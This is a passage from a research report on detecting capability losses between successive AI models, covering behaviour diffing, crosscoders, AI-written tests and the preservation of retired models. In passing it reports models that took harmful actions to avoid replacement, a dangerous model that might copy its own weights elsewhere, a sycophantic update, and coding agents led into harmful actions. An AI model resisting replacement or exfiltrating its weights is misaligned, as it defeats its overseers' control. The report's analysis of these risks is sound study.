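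frequency = (pairs where the judge chose an answer) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where it chose the predicted model's answer) / (pairs where it chose an answer)

A hypothesis with no predictive value would have an accuracy of about 50%.

They used the method to compare the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. One hypothesis was that the preview used more tables. It applied to 57 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 11.4%) and was correct for 55 of those 57 (an accuracy of 96.5%). A direct count confirmed the change, with Markdown tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a mathematical typesetting format, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Nobody had documented these changes before.

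Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues object that this score doesn't distinguish rare but reliable differences from common but weak ones. A difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, but so does one that appears in every pair and identifies the right model 55% of the time. Someone looking for losses would usually want to know about the first, because averages hide rare but consistent failures.

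Using more tables is a change in style rather than a loss of capability. Two other comparisons came closer to finding losses, both involving newer models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a particular way. A Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, as the method reported, but its average answer had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. A Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman gave shorter and more repetitive answers. The method also reported more invented facts in both models, but that finding is weaker evidence because the judge had instructions not to use outside knowledge and so could not properly check facts.

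The method missed the only change the researchers knew was there, the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender. The model showed this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. When Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts, both the original and the fine-tuned model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no clear difference between them. The judge was also inconsistent, labeling one answer containing the words "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another with the same words as neutral.

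This method could miss a rare loss even with a perfect judge. Suppose the program needs five similar descriptions to form a cluster. With 1,000 prompts, a difference that appears in 1% of answers would produce at least five about 97% of the time. One that appears in 0.5% would do so 56% of the time, and one that appears in 0.1% almost never would. Kempf and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so their comparison could not have found a loss that affects only long documents.

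### A loss found without a test for it

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) criticise VibeCheck for not controlling which prompts it compares and for lacking rigorous statistical checks. Their own method groups prompts by topic and has an AI model propose one hypothesis per group, typically from 20 pairs of answers. A second AI model then uses the hypothesis to judge which of the two models being compared wrote each unseen answer. A statistical correction limits the share of false findings among the hypotheses that pass. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents to produce and check.

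One test case was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete texts about people and other subjects. The altered model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles and replaced facts with vague inventions. This looks like a real loss of capability, and the method found it without anyone specifying it in advance. The loss was mild. Ranking answers by the best hypothesis put a random answer from the altered model above one from the original 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

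In another case, Pope and colleagues directly edited the weights of a Llama 3 model to change ten facts, including one involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts and described entertainers as political figures. A standard set of yes-or-no questions about the model's personality had shown almost no change.

Nobody has a complete list of the differences between two real models, so these successes don't show how many differences such methods miss. Pope and colleagues therefore planted 36 personality traits, one at a time, and found each one in all four attempts. But they planted the traits by adding instructions to the prompt, used test prompts about personality, and counted an attempt as successful if any one of up to 35 hypotheses matched the trait. A slight decline in translating legal Swahili would be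 much harder to find, and the AI model that reads the answers would have to know enough Swahili to notice the mistakes.

### Comparing internal activity

A difference that rarely affects ordinary answers might still be visible inside the model. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers usually assume that each concept corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, called a direction. They also assume that these patterns overlap, which allows a model to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list.

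A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to break activations x down into such directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction in the current activations. "Sparse" means almost all the strengths are zero at any one time. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and work out what it represents by reading the passages where it is strongest. If those passages are all refusals, they label the feature "refusal".

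Sparse autoencoders can also help compare answers. Kempf and colleagues ran both Gemini versions' answers through a third model and looked for autoencoder features that were active more often on one version's answers. This worked about as well as their first method but gave more literal descriptions. For example, it described the extra tables as more "pipe and hyphen characters". It also missed the assumption about gender.

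A crosscoder compares the activations of the two models themselves. It processes the same text with both and learns one dictionary for the pair. Each feature has a single strength f but two directions, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the quantity that training minimises, which for an old and a new model is

L = ‖x_old − Σ fᵢdᵢ,old‖² + ‖x_new − Σ fᵢdᵢ,new‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖),

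averaged over the text. The first two terms measure how badly the dictionary reconstructs each model's activations. The third penalises heavy use of features, with λ setting the size of the penalty, and ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the old model, training can shrink its direction for the new one almost to nothing. The relative length

R = ‖d_old‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

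is then close to 1. It is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 0 for a feature exclusive to the new model.

Training favours shared features because each reduces the error for both models but takes up only one place in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret.

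Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, so that a feature in one model's part cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations. They also compared models with different internal designs, which matters because a new release may not share its predecessor's design. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3.

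To test whether a feature affected what a model wrote, they used steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing.

| Feature and model | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, Qwen3 | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer instead of a refusal |
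| American exceptionalism, Llama 3.1 | Assertions of American superiority | No clear effect |
| Refusal over copyright, GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe | An attempt at the requested song lyrics, mostly invented |

For the two political features, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models on 30 prompts each. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. They expected political features because of earlier research, but they didn't expect the copyright feature, so it is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. The copyright feature also shows that models can behave differently without differing in capability. Suppressing the refusals made GPT-OSS-20B try to reproduce the lyrics, but it still couldn't do so accurately.

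Across five training runs with different settings or random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that many of these features represent concepts both models have. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this and recommend the method only for producing leads that other tests must confirm.

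### Looking for what the old model had

Researchers mostly use these tools to find what is new in a model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to editing an encyclopedia by checking only the new entries, which saves time. An editor who did that would miss any old entry that had been removed. But a crosscoder processes both models the same way, so the training run that finds features exclusive to the new model also finds those exclusive to the old one. Anyone who still has the old weights can check the old model's exclusive features for possible losses.

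*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that this works, using deliberately altered models. The researchers trained three small models to forget hazardous knowledge, a process that can also damage harmless knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. They then trained a crosscoder on 200 million tokens of general text, had an AI model label its features and sort them by subject, and used the sorted features to predict which MMLU subjects the models had become worse at. The predictions were 92% to 98% accurate, depending on the model, compared with 47% for random choices. Further training on the passages that most strongly activated the affected features partly reversed the damage, which suggests that the features were connected to the losses.

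A second test used a Qwen model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The method found 63% of the MMLU-Pro subjects that had got worse, and 91.5% of the subjects it flagged had in fact got worse. These figures may be unreliable, because they conflict with the paper's results for two simpler methods. Those results are possible only if every subject got worse, but a precision of 91.5% means that some did not. Even if the figures are correct, the method missed more than a third of the subjects that got worse.

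Neither test compared successive releases of a commercial model, where the changes are broader. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied its new crosscoder to frontier models. Using features found only in an older release to find lost abilities is reasonable and has some support from small models, but these studies have not shown that it works for ordinary upgrades.

Some apparent losses will be false. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, explain that the penalty in the original crosscoder can split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. A tester would then see a loss and a gain although nothing had changed. To detect this, they measure how much a feature helps to reconstruct each model's activations, regardless of the lengths of its directions. When *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret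 Chat-Tuning* (2025) applied this check to a model fine-tuned on medical data, 235 of the 246 features that seemed exclusive to the new model were false. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, instead of penalising all activity, produced no false ones. These counts are of apparent gains, but the same fault would create false losses.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, often about similar things, such as chatbot behaviour. If a feature for refusing requests appears only in the old model, the new model may therefore have a slightly different version of it. A feature may also disappear because a better one has replaced it. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares checkpoints from pretraining, features that detected particular words faded as features for broader grammatical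 categories replaced them.

A model can also lose an ability without leaving an exclusive feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forgetting in which a feature fades or becomes tangled with others from forgetting in which later layers stop reading it correctly. In the second case, the ability would be hidden rather than erased. The feature is still present, so a crosscoder could list it as shared even though the model no longer uses it properly. The paper demonstrated its approach on an image model, but *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) points to a related problem in language models. It found that supervised fine-tuning created many features specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning mostly changed the strength of shared ones. A tester who examines only the exclusive features could therefore miss losses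 caused by reinforcement learning.

When both models have the same design, a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between their activations is simpler than a crosscoder and may work better. Dumas and colleagues compared the two methods on a small Gemma base model and its chat version. Adding the autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. They measured the overall change in predictions rather than lost abilities.

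### Tests that AI models write

A third approach uses ordinary tests but has an AI model invent them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, asked GPT-4o to propose tasks for itself, write programs to set and score them, and discard any that resembled earlier ones. After 5,000 rounds it had 1,330 distinct tasks, at a cost of about ten cents each. Some exposed failures that a person might not think to look for. For example, GPT-4o reversed the words of a sentence and capitalised them as instructed, but did not follow the further instruction to replace "dog" with "cat".

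Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly matched the automatic scores, but the automatic judge was slightly too lenient, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. Both problems matter when looking for losses, because a lenient judge will mark some of the new model's failures as correct, and hard tasks are often the ones where scores have enough room to show a decline.

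The tasks also depend on the model that writes them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, including more unusual ones, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. About a fifth of GPT-4o's own proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so its collection was far from complete.

A tester could look for losses by generating tasks for the old model and giving the same tasks to its successor. Lu and colleagues gave tasks generated for GPT-4o to Llama 3 8B, a weaker model from another company. This showed that the tasks can be reused, but did not show that they can reveal what an upgrade has lost. Both models would need several attempts at each task, as in any item-by-item comparison.

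*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) covers a single field more systematically. OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 problems, about 109 for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than o3-mini in geometry and probability but better in linear algebra and differential equations, differences that an overall score would hide. With 109 problems per capability, though, a drop from 70% between two models would have to be about 12 points to stand out from noise, if the models' results vary independently. Testing 78 capabilities at the usual 5% level would also produce about four false alarms if nothing had changed.

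To save money, the system can test only some capabilities and estimate the rest. It assumes that a model performs similarly on capabilities with similar descriptions, and it next tests the capability whose estimate is most uncertain. This is sensible for mapping a model's general strengths, but it could miss a narrow loss. If a new model had become worse at integration by parts but stayed good at other kinds of integration, the system might predict a good score for integration by parts and never test it.

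AI-written tests can also preserve old mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) tested this in ordinary software by inserting 60,780 faults into past code changes and having AI models write tests for the faulty code. The tests treated 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour and revealed only 2.4% to 4.8%. Similarly, if someone comparing language models used the old model's answers as the standard, a correct answer from the new model would look like a loss wherever the old one had been wrong.

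## Keeping old models: what it makes possible and what it costs

Most ways of finding an unsuspected loss need the old model as well as the new one. After a developer retires the old model, outsiders can run a new test only on its successor. If the successor fails, they can't tell whether it has lost the ability or the old model never had it.

The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers might not have been resolved if OpenAI had already withdrawn the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor needed that version to follow up the results for primes with a test on composite numbers. Without it, the June version's low score would have looked like a severe loss of capability, and nobody outside OpenAI could have shown otherwise.

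In the thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer on Google's forum wrote that only a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did a certain task reliably, and that Gemini 3 Flash invented material 90% of the time. Google shut the Flash Lite preview down on 31 March 2026. The developer has thousands of logs, which may show that the old model did better on those requests. But people outside Google can no longer use the Gemini API to test whether it was also better at similar tasks, or whether the old prompt simply suited it.

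### What old scores and saved answers can replace

Old scores help only if the test has not changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes such a change by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. The rest were no longer publicly available, needed major changes to the test software, or had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

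METR's new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. If GPT-4 had been unavailable and METR had compared GPT-4's old estimate with GPT-5's new one, the ratio would have been 25, which matches neither set of tasks. All these estimates have wide error ranges, but mixing old and new ones would add an error that nobody could measure. METR had run the new tasks on two other models, another GPT-4 version and o1-preview, before OpenAI deprecated those models.

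The same tasks can give different results when run in different software. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Anthropic had a similar problem when it compared Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on DeepSearchQA.

Saved answers are more useful than saved scores, because people can grade them again by a new standard. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) did this with stored conversations between users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It found failures in 41.7% of them, compared with under 10% for newer models, and users missed most of the failures in both groups. Two kinds of failure, including giving people more than they asked for, made up a larger share of the unnoticed failures in newer models. This doesn't mean they became more common overall, because the total failure rate fell by more than three quarters, and a kind of failure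 would have to more than quadruple its share to become more frequent.

But saved answers can't show how a model would respond to a new prompt. A single saved answer to each question also tells us little about how likely the model was to pass that question.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Neither rule requires the provider to keep the model itself usable, as Ku and Siddiqui (2026) point out in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*. In their sample of 22 model retirements at three providers, the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months.

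A recommended replacement can't substitute for a model that is no longer available. Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, advised users of Llama 3.3 70B to move to GPT-OSS 120B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models' decisions on 50 cases that each called for approval or refusal. The models' usual decisions differed in 19 cases, and the approval rate fell from 46% with Llama to 12% with GPT-OSS. Chance explains little of this, because the models rarely changed their decisions when asked again. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since GPT-OSS had a reasoning setting and a much higher limit on output length.

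### Whether a fault is new, inherited or harder to see

An old model also helps explain its successor's faults. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compared successive models on the same combinations of task and harness (the program through which a model edits files and runs commands). Each model attempted each combination four times.

In 403 of 719 combinations, at least one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 ended in harm. The number fell to 183 with Opus 4.8, and 176 of those had also gone wrong with Opus 4.6, so only seven faults seemed to be new. The study's two Qwen models showed the same pattern, with 388 inherited faults and five new ones. A tester with only the newer models would have found the same faults but could not have told which few were new.

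The inherited faults had become less frequent and therefore easier to miss. In the 176 combinations where both Opus models did harm, the average share of harmful attempts fell from 95.0% to 76.6%. Someone who tried each combination once would have missed about 5% of these faults in the old model and 23% in the new one. The decline was much smaller between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 93.6% to 89.0%.

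Four attempts are too few to prove that a fault is new. If both models do harm in 20% of attempts, there is a 41% chance that the old one will do no harm in four attempts. Some of the seven apparently new faults may therefore also exist in Opus 4.6 but not have appeared in its four attempts. More attempts with Opus 4.6 could settle this, but only while it remains available.

Model retirements have already made one such comparison hard to follow up. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) measured biases, including sycophancy, in an older and a newer model from each of four developers. The newer model scored as less biased in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of the models needed to study the exceptions are no longer available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

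### Storing a model and keeping it usable

A developer can keep a model's weights without letting anyone use them. To run the model again, it also needs the program that divides text into tokens, the software that computes the answers, the original settings and suitable hardware. Once the model runs, the developer can let selected researchers use it, or offer it to every customer. These levels of preservation differ greatly in cost, and most research purposes don't need the most expensive one:

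| Purpose | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Grade old answers by a new standard | Saved answers |
| Leave later study possible | Stored weights |
| Let the developer check a loss that someone reports late | A model that the developer can run |
| Let outsiders confirm the loss with a new test | Research access by prompt |
| Compare internal activity, or retrain lightly to recover an ability | Research access to the weights |
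| Keep existing software working, or send risky requests to the old model | Continued customer access at normal speed |

Confirming a capability loss discovered late therefore doesn't require public access to the old model. But if only the developer can run that model, outsiders have to take the developer's word for the result, and the developer has a commercial interest in it.

Open-weight models avoid much of this problem because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them. Researchers can repeat Cacioli's comparison of Llama and Qwen models as long as someone has copies and can run them. Outsiders won't be able to repeat Xu and Wu's study of GPT releases once OpenAI withdraws the models.

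### What developers have promised and done

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of comparing past models with modern ones, users' attachment to particular models, and the possible welfare of the models themselves. It also cited tests in which some models took harmful actions to avoid replacement. Anthropic called the promise a small, low-cost first step. The promise does not give anyone outside the company a right to use the weights.

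Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app, and to others through the API on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to approve requests liberally but does not commit to doing the same for its other models. It chose Opus 3 because users and researchers found its character unusually interesting, not for its usefulness in detecting capability losses.

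For other models, customers get at least 60 days' notice before requests start to fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies, and says the company hopes to make past models public again at some point. It lists Opus 4.6 as available until at least 5 February 2027. Until then, anyone can run MRCR on Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 to find out whether the long-context ability that fell sharply in 4.7 has returned in 4.8.

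OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o took much longer and met more resistance. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. In January 2026, OpenAI said that some of these users had needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models now addressed both concerns and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, but business and education customers could use it in customised versions of the chatbot until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

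Two dated GPT-4o versions, from August and November 2024, remain in the API until 14 January 2027. Neither is the sycophantic update of April 2025, so keeping "GPT-4o" available doesn't preserve every model people used under that name.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. The remaining GPT-4o versions received only three months. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. Customers lose their fine-tuned versions when the model they were built on is shut down. These rules are still an improvement on OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, an early programming model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticised that withdrawal as hasty and harmful to research.

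Google often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and announced on 8 October that requests naming that model would go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps customers' software running, but it can mislead testers. Anyone who repeats Yu and colleagues' comparison of these two models through the same service will now compare Gemini 3.8 Flash with itself. Because the requests don't fail, the tester may not notice the substitution and may conclude that the upgrade caused no losses.

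Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted longer but ended in the same way. In September 2026 Google restricted it to existing users but said it was not deprecated. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google deprecated it on 2 November and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes retired models as "permanently deactivated". That phrase concerns access and doesn't establish that Google has deleted the weights.

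### The cost of running old models

Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. This is plausible, because a model has to stay loaded on expensive chips to answer promptly, even when few people use it, and engineers have to keep its software working.

Storage is a much smaller problem. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping the model ready to run at all times is the large expense, but researchers seldom need that.

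Suppose an old model needs 16 chips. Keeping it loaded for a 30-day month uses 16 × 720 = 11,520 chip-hours. Loading it once a month for an eight-hour session of queued tests uses 16 × 8 = 128 chip-hours, or about 1% as many. Researchers would have to wait for their answers, which matters little for a benchmark but rules out ordinary commercial use. These figures exclude engineers' time, which may cost more than the chips if few people use the service.

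Old software also stops working as the systems around it change. A developer can store the model with a frozen copy of its software, but may have to fix security flaws and move the package to new hardware when the old chips wear out. Test programs also become outdated. METR would have had to significantly change its tool-calling software to test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Anthropic's newest API version no longer accepts a temperature setting, so researchers who want to repeat an old test at temperature 0 need an earlier API version and a model that still allows the setting.

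Moving a model to new hardware could also change its answers without changing its weights, as the compiler bug on Claude's servers did in 2025. To check for such faults, the developer can record many answers to each of a few hundred varied prompts before retiring the model, then repeat the prompts after restoring it. If the pass probabilities match, later comparisons are more trustworthy.

### Dangerous models and trusted archives

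Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, raises a more serious objection. People often discover a model's abilities months after its release. If one of those abilities turned out to be designing biological weapons, the developer might need to shut the model down quickly, but someone could still steal the stored weights, or the model itself might copy them elsewhere. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to keep every model.

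This is a good argument against an unconditional promise. One reader of the essay proposed in a comment that such a model be kept offline in a highly secure facility, where safety researchers could study it for a limited time before deleting it. That would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, and even a small risk may be too much for a sufficiently dangerous model. The objection is weaker for an ordinary old model whose more capable successors are already in use, because attackers would still have better targets if it were deleted.

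Public access to old models also carries a safety risk for customers who stay with them. The V³AST-Bench results suggest that older coding agents are easier to lead into harmful actions. Researchers can reduce this risk by running the agents on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it.

Several proposals would give researchers access to old models without reopening every model to the public. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, call for retiring models in ways that allow research across versions while respecting developers' interest in restricting access. According to vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, they suggest loading old models on request, charging users for access and monitoring, and not penalising developers who keep outdated models available. They also consider using a public or third-party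 host and releasing old models as open weights.

vale.rocks doubts that most of this will happen. Fees would exclude people with little money, and a company could refuse a journalist who wanted to expose a fault. There may be too little demand to support a separate host. Open release would be best for preservation, but it could reveal methods that the company still uses. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Model History is Being Lost* suggests a charitable foundation, which would not need to make a profit but would still need developers to hand over their weights.

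An independent archive could address some of these concerns by accepting prompts and returning answers without releasing the weights. It would have less reason than the developer to refuse an embarrassing test, and it could keep models after the company closes, which Anthropic's promise does not cover. Its costs are unknown, and it would be an attractive target for thieves if it held many companies' models. For most old models, the developer could provide much of the same benefit with fewer copies of the weights by running outsiders' tests on request, provided that it could not choose which results to publish.

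### Attachment, and the chance that nobody looks

Some people think keeping a popular old model available does harm in itself. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model was so good at catering to people's preferences. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes two users who saw it differently. One called GPT-4o "a vital accessibility aid", and the other described its support for people with chronic illness and disabilities.

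These reactions don't show how much of GPT-4o's appeal came from flattery and how much from abilities its successors lack. *When Better Means Less* found that the replacements wrote less fully original creative material, so attachment probably isn't the whole explanation. To separate the two, researchers would need to test GPT-4o and its successors on new tasks where flattery could not help. That is a reason to give researchers access to GPT-4o even if OpenAI was right to remove it from ChatGPT.

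The remaining objection is that hardly anyone will use an archive. Interest in old models does fade, and faster than it used to. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 language models through the papers that used them as research tools. Use rose after release, peaked and declined, and the period of heavy use became 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, models released three years later would have a period of heavy use less than half as long.

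Scientific use of models released in 2023 peaked about a year and a half after release, close to the median age at retirement in Ku and Siddiqui's sample. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different models and papers appear some time after the work behind them. But it suggests that developers may withdraw some models while researchers are still publishing results based on them. For closed models, withdrawal could also cause part of the decline in scientific use after the peak.

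Low use is also a poor measure of an archive's value for detecting losses. Narayanan and Kapoor needed the March version of GPT-4 for a single set of 500 numbers, and METR needed its old models for one new set of tasks. A developer that expects a handful of such requests a year has good reason to end public access, but loading the model for those few requests takes very little computing time.

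## How to test an upgrade for hidden losses

Software developers usually check an update with regression tests, rerunning old test cases after each change and treating any new failure as a bug. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that this approach fails for language models that companies use through an API. They tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on labeling comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two datasets, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible upgrade.

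Overall, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. Of the upgrades that raised accuracy, 88% still made at least one correct label wrong, so a rule that blocks an upgrade after one new failure would block most of these upgrades. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases and setting a limit on how far each group's score may fall. In their data from GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the new errors.

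The best prompt also changed between models. In one upgrade, accuracy on general web comments fell from 93.8% to 73.3% with a detailed instruction, but only from 93.3% to 82.0% with two worked examples. These figures are a poor measure of skill, because 959 of the 1,000 comments were non-toxic and a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have beaten every model. But they show that a test result depends on both the model and the prompt, so testers need to record both.

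### Save the old model's answers early

Testers should start saving answers when they adopt a model, because many will not do so after the developer announces a shutdown. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code changes that replaced retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and estimates that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. By then it was too late to collect new answers from the old model, though some of the applications may no longer have been in use. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite.

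The archive should contain several full answers to each prompt, along with the system prompt, settings, model version and date. Testers may later want to grade the answers differently, which they can't do if they saved only the scores. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 answers from their comparison of GPT models, so others can rescore them without access to the models.

### Choose the tests and the limits

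A random sample of real requests shows how the upgrade will affect most users, but it can easily miss rare tasks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends a fixed set of core tasks and past failures, which a company reruns whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the documents the system uses. For abilities that neither the sample nor the fixed set covers, testers can borrow from a broad list such as CapTrack. Thede and colleagues published its code and about 19,300 test cases, drawn from 28 benchmarks.

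Next, testers should try each item a few times on the old model. They can drop items it passes every time, but should keep those where a failure would be serious, such as calculating a drug dose.

The answers from this trial should not count in the main comparison. If the old model passes an item 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of passing it three times in a row in the trial. If testers keep the item for that reason and then count those three passes, the old model will look better than it is and the new one will seem to have declined. Xu and Wu used their screening answers only to choose benchmarks and left them out of the main analysis.

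Testers should also decide in advance how large a loss they will accept, so that enthusiasm for the new model doesn't influence the limit. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate limit for each kind of risk. A coding assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests, always produce valid JSON (a data format that other programs read) and never fail a security test.

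Testing a requirement that a model never make a certain error takes many attempts. A model that breaks the format 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of producing five valid answers in a row. After 300 valid answers in a row, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Chishti and colleagues ran each of their 25 prompts only three to five times, so their trial illustrates the method but can't establish that a model meets such a requirement.

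### Run the two models side by side

Testers should send each item to both models at about the same time, in random order, because the service may change from hour to hour. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for nearly three months. Its average score varied in repeating patterns that together spanned about 14% of the scale. They suggest daily and weekly changes in server load as a possible cause, but one of the patterns didn't match the predicted length, and results from a single problem may not generalize. Alternating the models takes almost no extra effort and protects against such effects whatever their cause.

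Comparing the old model with itself also helps, because two sets of answers from the same model should show no real difference. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan also checked that the method could find a known change, by training models on medical advice that included a controlled share of harmful answers. Customers who can't train the model could instead compare it with a smaller one from the same family, which should do worse on at least some items.

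The comparison should cover every reasoning setting the organisation uses. When it reasoned before answering, one of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, seemed unaffected by training data that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. That experiment measured harmful tendencies, but reasoning settings also affect capability. In Toloka's office tasks, a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate by 2.5 points but left GPT-5.6 Sol's almost unchanged.

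### How many attempts an item needs

Suppose the pass probability of one item falls from 90% to 70%. The table shows how often Fisher's exact test, which Xu and Wu used, would detect the fall:

| Attempts per model | Typical result | p-value of that result | Chance of detection at p < 0.05 | Chance of detection at p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 correct, then 7 | 0.58 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 45 correct, then 35 | 0.023 | 64% | 29% |

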